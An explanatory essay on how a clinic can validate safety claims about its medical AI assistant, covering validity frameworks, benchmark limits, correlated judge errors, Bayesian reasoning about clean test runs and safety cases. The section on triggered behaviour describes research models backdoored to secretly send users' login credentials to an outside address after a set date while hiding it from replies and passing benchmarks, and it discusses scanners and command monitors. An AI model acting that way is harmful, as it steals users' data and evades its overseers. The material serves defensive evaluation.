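Suppose the clinic's model has good benchmark scores, many satisfied users and a clean result on the private test. Together, these still don't establish that the assistant is safe, because the benchmarks were run on the original weights, the users had other purposes, and the private test covers only the kinds of messages the clinic thought to include. The clinic should write down its claim first and then work out what evidence would support it.

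### From the claim to the evidence

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) explain how to do this with ideas from educational and psychological testing. For them, validity depends on what someone infers from a test, and they quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

In their example, an AI system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two use similar techniques. It is poor evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policymakers' guide to the same framework, also starts with identifying the exact claim.

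A claim can be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as the share of emergency messages that receive a reply delaying care. It can also be about a construct, an abstract quality such as trustworthiness that people can't measure directly. A clinic that called its assistant trustworthy would first have to define the word and then show that its tests measure trustworthiness in that sense.

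The evidence the clinic needs also depends on how far the test is from the claim:

- **The test measures the criterion itself.** The private test counts replies that delay care. The clinic has to show that its messages cover the emergencies patients actually have (content validity) and that the results carry over to live use (external validity).
- **The test measures a different criterion.** A leaderboard counts refusals of harmful requests. The clinic would need evidence that models with better refusal scores also mishandle fewer emergencies (criterion validity), and it has none.
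- **The argument goes through a construct.** Someone might say that a high refusal rate shows a careful model, and that careful models handle emergencies well. Both steps need evidence (construct validity).

Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test result. If nurses read the assistant's replies less carefully because it passed its test, the result has made the deployment less safe.

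An imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. For example, six hundred replies with no failures can support the claim that the assistant fails on at most 0.5% of messages like last year's, though they can't show that it mishandles fewer than one emergency in a thousand.

### What each signal can establish

The next table shows what each of the three signals can establish about each of the five kinds of safety claim. "Support" means a signal can put a numerical limit on the failure rate for cases like those tested. The last column assumes that the deployer tests its own configuration.

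| Safety claim | Public benchmarks | User community | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Refute or weakly support | Refute | Refute or support |
| Resists attack | Refute or weakly support | Refute | Refute or weakly support |
| Lacks dangerous capabilities | Refute | Refute | Refute, or weakly support if testers remove the safeguards |
| Treats ordinary users well | Refute, for the few harms covered | Refute, or weakly support for visible faults | Refute or support |
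| Has no hidden behaviour | Not address | Not address | Not address |

"Refute" appears more often than "support" because a confirmed failure proves that the model can fail that way, while a success shows only that it didn't fail that time. If a user publishes a working exploit that a model wrote, that shows the model can write exploits, no matter how many other users found it harmless.

Refuting a claim about a rate takes more than one failure. If an assistant's true rate is one in a thousand, a single failure in 600 messages is unsurprising, but three or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

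Private tests are rated only "weakly support" for attacks because an attacker can invent a method the testers didn't try. Ordinary patients don't adapt their messages to defeat the assistant, so a random sample of their past messages is a better guide to future ones.

Running every model through the same procedure doesn't make the results valid. The scoring that put GPT-2 Small above Llama 3.2 3B on AirBench, for example, treated both models identically. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines comparisons of attack success rates, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid results.

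### When agreeing signals count once

Three signals that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they could have been wrong separately. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for judge models. Nine leading models from seven companies labelled sentence pairs, for example by whether the second sentence followed from the first. Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

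effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for independent judges of similar accuracy. On two other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel.

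Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so judges might share fewer mistakes with a clear safety rubric. But the models also provided about two effective votes on a separate task, where they chose the better of two answers. If the errors of HELM Safety's two judges had the same correlation of 0.391, the judges would count as about 1.4 effective votes.

Shared prompts have a similar effect. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harm questions for near-copies by comparing their eight-character sequences. It found 38 redundant questions, all from one source, leaving 162. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.9% for 162 questions, instead of 1.5% for 200.

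Benchmarks with different names can also share material. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people who build safety tests described reusing existing datasets. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a well-known dataset, were rewordings of the same few. A benchmark that reuses a dataset inherits its definition of harm, so two benchmarks may agree because they miss the same harms.

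A model's reputation also often depends on its benchmark scores. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuned models that collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond benchmark results. If a model tops a leaderboard, people download it and forum users repeat its score. The downloads and praise then mostly reflect the score, so a deployer who counts all three as separate signals overstates the evidence.

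The clinic can test for this by supposing the leaderboard was wrong and asking which other evidence would change. Downloads and forum praise probably would change, but the nurses' verdicts on last year's messages wouldn't, unless the clinic had copied its test from the same benchmark.

### Why a single grade misleads

Some deployers may want to combine the signals into one grade. Suppose the clinic scores two models from 0 to 1 on four counts and takes the average:

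| | Benchmarks | Reputation | Random messages | Emergencies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Model A has the higher average but mishandles one emergency in five. With 200 emergencies a month, that is 40 patients, compared with two for model B. Averaging lets popularity offset these failures, though no amount of popularity makes up for them.

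A model's safety can vary widely between areas of harm. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters in seven such areas. Compliance ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for designing surveillance. Mistral Nemo, the smallest model, helped with every surveillance request but only 26.7% of the trafficking requests. Requests that presented a harmful task as an engineering problem tended to get past safety training. A company deploying one of these models to help engineers would not see this weakness in an average across the seven areas.

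Higher accuracy can come with worse safety results. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared two ways of letting models look up medical documents. The more autonomous method was slightly more accurate (78.1% against 76.0%), but it produced more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%) and more dangerously overconfident answers (8.0% against 5.7%). The accuracy gap is well within the margin of error, so a clinic that chose on accuracy alone would gain little and might lose some safety.

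Gringras estimated the reliability of an overall safety score at 0.251, which is another reason to avoid a single grade. The clinic should keep its pass marks separate and reject any model that misses one.

### What 600 clean replies are worth

Suppose the assistant passes the 600-message test without a failure, and the clinic wants to know whether the assistant's overall failure rate is nearer 0.1% or 1%. The chance of seeing no failures is about 55% (0.999^600) if the rate is 0.1%, and about 0.24% (0.99^600) if it is 1%. The result therefore favours the lower rate by about 228 to 1. If the clinic had thought the two rates equally likely before the test, it would now be 99.6% sure of the lower one.

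This assumes that the test can detect the harm. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that it can't detect the relevant harm at all, perhaps because the messages leave out the situations in which it occurs. A test like that comes back clean whatever the true rate is. If b is the chance that the test is blind in this way, the ratio becomes:

ratio = (b + (1 − b) × 0.999^600) / (b + (1 − b) × 0.99^600)

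If b is 0.3, this is 0.684 / 0.302, or about 2.3 to 1. A clinic that started with even odds would be only 69% sure that the lower rate is correct.

| Chance that the test is blind | Ratio favouring 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 228 |
| 1% | 45 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the messages are a random sample and fail independently, that clinicians label every reply correctly, and that only two failure rates are possible. It also assumes that the test either works fully or not at all, and that the chance of it not working is the same at both failure rates. The 30% is a judgement rather than a measurement. A real test would probably detect some harms and miss others, so the clinic should make a separate estimate for each harm on its list.

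More messages of the same kind wouldn't help. With b at 0.3, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, however many messages the clinic sends. Doubling the number from 600 to 1,200 would lower the ratio from 2.3 to 1.7. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the clinic should expect about one failure in 1,200 messages, so a longer clean run is stronger evidence that the test is blind. Reducing the chance of blindness from 30% to 10% would raise the ratio for the original 600 messages from 2.3 to 5.8. After a few hundred clean replies, the clinic should spend its time on improving coverage.

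The clinic could check the test by running it on a deliberately faulty copy of the assistant, one instructed to reassure every patient, and seeing whether the graders report delayed care. If they do, the test can detect that harm; otherwise, the clinic learns before relying on the test that it can miss it.

Planted faults work only for harms that someone has thought of. A team might not foresee, for example, that patients who get instant replies at night could stop phoning the emergency line. This harm wouldn't appear in any single reply, so reading more replies wouldn't reveal it. Borrowed tests help little in estimating such gaps, because only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed documented their blind spots.

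### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is the extreme case of poor coverage, because a test without the trigger cannot detect it. Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrated this with two small Qwen models that use tools to do software work. They trained the models to work normally until the system date reached a chosen year, and then to also send the user's login credentials to an outside address.

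Once the date arrived, the models did this on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main test, none of their replies to the user mentioned it. Four public benchmarks, including BBQ and XSTest from HELM Safety, did not reliably separate these models from clean ones with the same training.

Such a model would look safe on all three signals. Benchmark testers would run it before the date and see normal scores. Users would praise it, since its work is good and its replies mention nothing else. A private test in the clinic's own software would also show no problem if the clinic ran it before the date. The clinic could set the server's clock forward, but the researchers point out that the trigger could instead be a region, an account or a topic.

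Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models that offers some help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On those figures, a clean scan cuts the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. But the tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the clinic's model is larger. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

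Another method searches for the subject of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model with a known backdoor. The top-ranked prompts were closely related to the real trigger, but none set off the behaviour, so they would give an investigator a useful lead but not proof.

Watching what the model does is more practical. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool command before it runs. A small classifier screens every command, and a judge model reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

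If the clinic's assistant issues 20,000 commands a month, that false-alarm rate would mean about 350 alarms. Because the assistant only needs to read the current patient's record and book appointments, a simpler option is for the software to reject every other command and the server to block outgoing connections. A hidden instruction to send records elsewhere would then fail, even if nobody had discovered the trigger. These limits wouldn't stop a backdoor that changed the assistant's medical advice.

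### A safety argument for the clinic

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine this kind of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Its three parts are claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

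The clinic can't yet support its original claim of fewer than one delayed emergency in a thousand, so it might start with a weaker one:

| Part | What the clinic writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | When adults write in English or Spanish, fewer than 1% of messages describing an emergency will get an unreviewed reply that delays care. |
| Evidence | The whole system, including the filter, made no errors on 300 written emergencies. Clinicians graded every reply. |
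| Argument | With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is 3 / 300, or 1%. |
| Assumptions | Real emergencies are no harder than the written ones, Spanish messages are no harder than English ones, and the clinicians' labels are right. |
| Added safeguards | The filter sends any message that mentions a symptom to a nurse. The software rejects all commands except the few the assistant needs. |
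| Monitoring | Nurses read 300 random replies a month and trace how the assistant handled every emergency they learn of. Software checks the weights and settings every night. |
| Withdrawal | After one delayed emergency, or two failures in a monthly sample, nurses go back to reading every reply before it goes out. |

The clinic doesn't cite the model's popularity as evidence, because popularity has no bearing on the claim. But if someone in the user community reports that the original model gives dangerous advice in Spanish, the clinic should check whether the report undermines one of its assumptions. Benchmark scores helped the clinic choose the model but are weak evidence of how it handles emergencies.

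The monthly sample takes a nurse about five hours. If the overall failure rate rose to 1%, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure and an 80% chance of containing at least two. At a rate of 0.1%, two or more failures would occur in about 4% of months, so false alarms would be rare. The sample would contain only about three emergencies, so nurses also have to trace the emergencies they learn of from hospital letters and complaints.

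Writing the argument down shows where it is weakest. The filter may miss a message that mentions an emergency only in passing, and the written emergencies may include too few like it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls facts that could undo a claim "defeaters" and lists them alongside the evidence in a worked example about a coding agent. The clinic could do the same and name someone to check each defeater.

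The conclusion of that worked example is that a case for deployment could succeed once the developers have added certain controls and collected certain evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. The clinic might reach a similar position, because a 1% limit still allows two delayed emergencies a month. If its managers decided that this was too many, nurses would keep reading every reply while the clinic collected more evidence.

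Some developers of open-weight models already expect deployers to do much of this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) advises deployers to test its model in their own language and field, require confirmation before consequential actions, and keep human review for high-impact decisions. It also tells them to log the model version, compression, chat template and sampling settings so they can investigate incidents.

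### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

When the clinic moves to a new version of its model, it may want to reuse the old argument instead of repeating every test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a rule for a similar situation. The Code is voluntary and applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to clinics. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

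- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know that model well enough to have assessed it, and must allow a safety margin for any gaps in that knowledge. If these conditions are met, the developer can skip outside evaluation of the new model for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

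The clinic could adopt most of this rule. It applies to one risk at a time, compares single versions and sets an expiry date for borrowed evidence. Benchmark scores are only one of its three conditions, so a matching score isn't enough.

But the condition on capability would mislead the clinic. A lower score is reassuring for the risks the Code deals with, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, because these tend to grow as models become more capable. A less capable medical assistant, though, may miss more emergencies. The clinic also can't assume that its assistant is similarly safe to the original model, because it knows the assistant has been compressed and fine-tuned, which are important differences.

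### Screening with public signals

Public signals are most useful before the private test, when a deployer has many candidates and little time. Grading one model on the clinic's full set of 1,100 messages takes about 18 hours, so testing 12 models would take about 220 hours and testing only the three most promising would take about 55. Ruling out the other nine using leaderboards and forums might take an afternoon.

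Screening works because the clinic can use another model if it wrongly rejects a good one, and the private test can still catch a bad one that it wrongly keeps. The clinic should use public signals to remove models with clearly bad results, such as a very high attack success rate or a confirmed report of malicious code, and not to choose the best one. Before rejecting a model, it should check that the bad result came from the weights and not from a host's filter or settings.

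The EU Code similarly calls for developers to run light, often automated evaluations at set points in a model's life, and to investigate further if the results warrant it.

A deployer with less at stake can stop sooner. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices, with a clerk checking the totals, may need only the public signals and a short trial. Even a deployer with only an hour can read the replies to 60 of its own messages, which is enough to catch a common failure.
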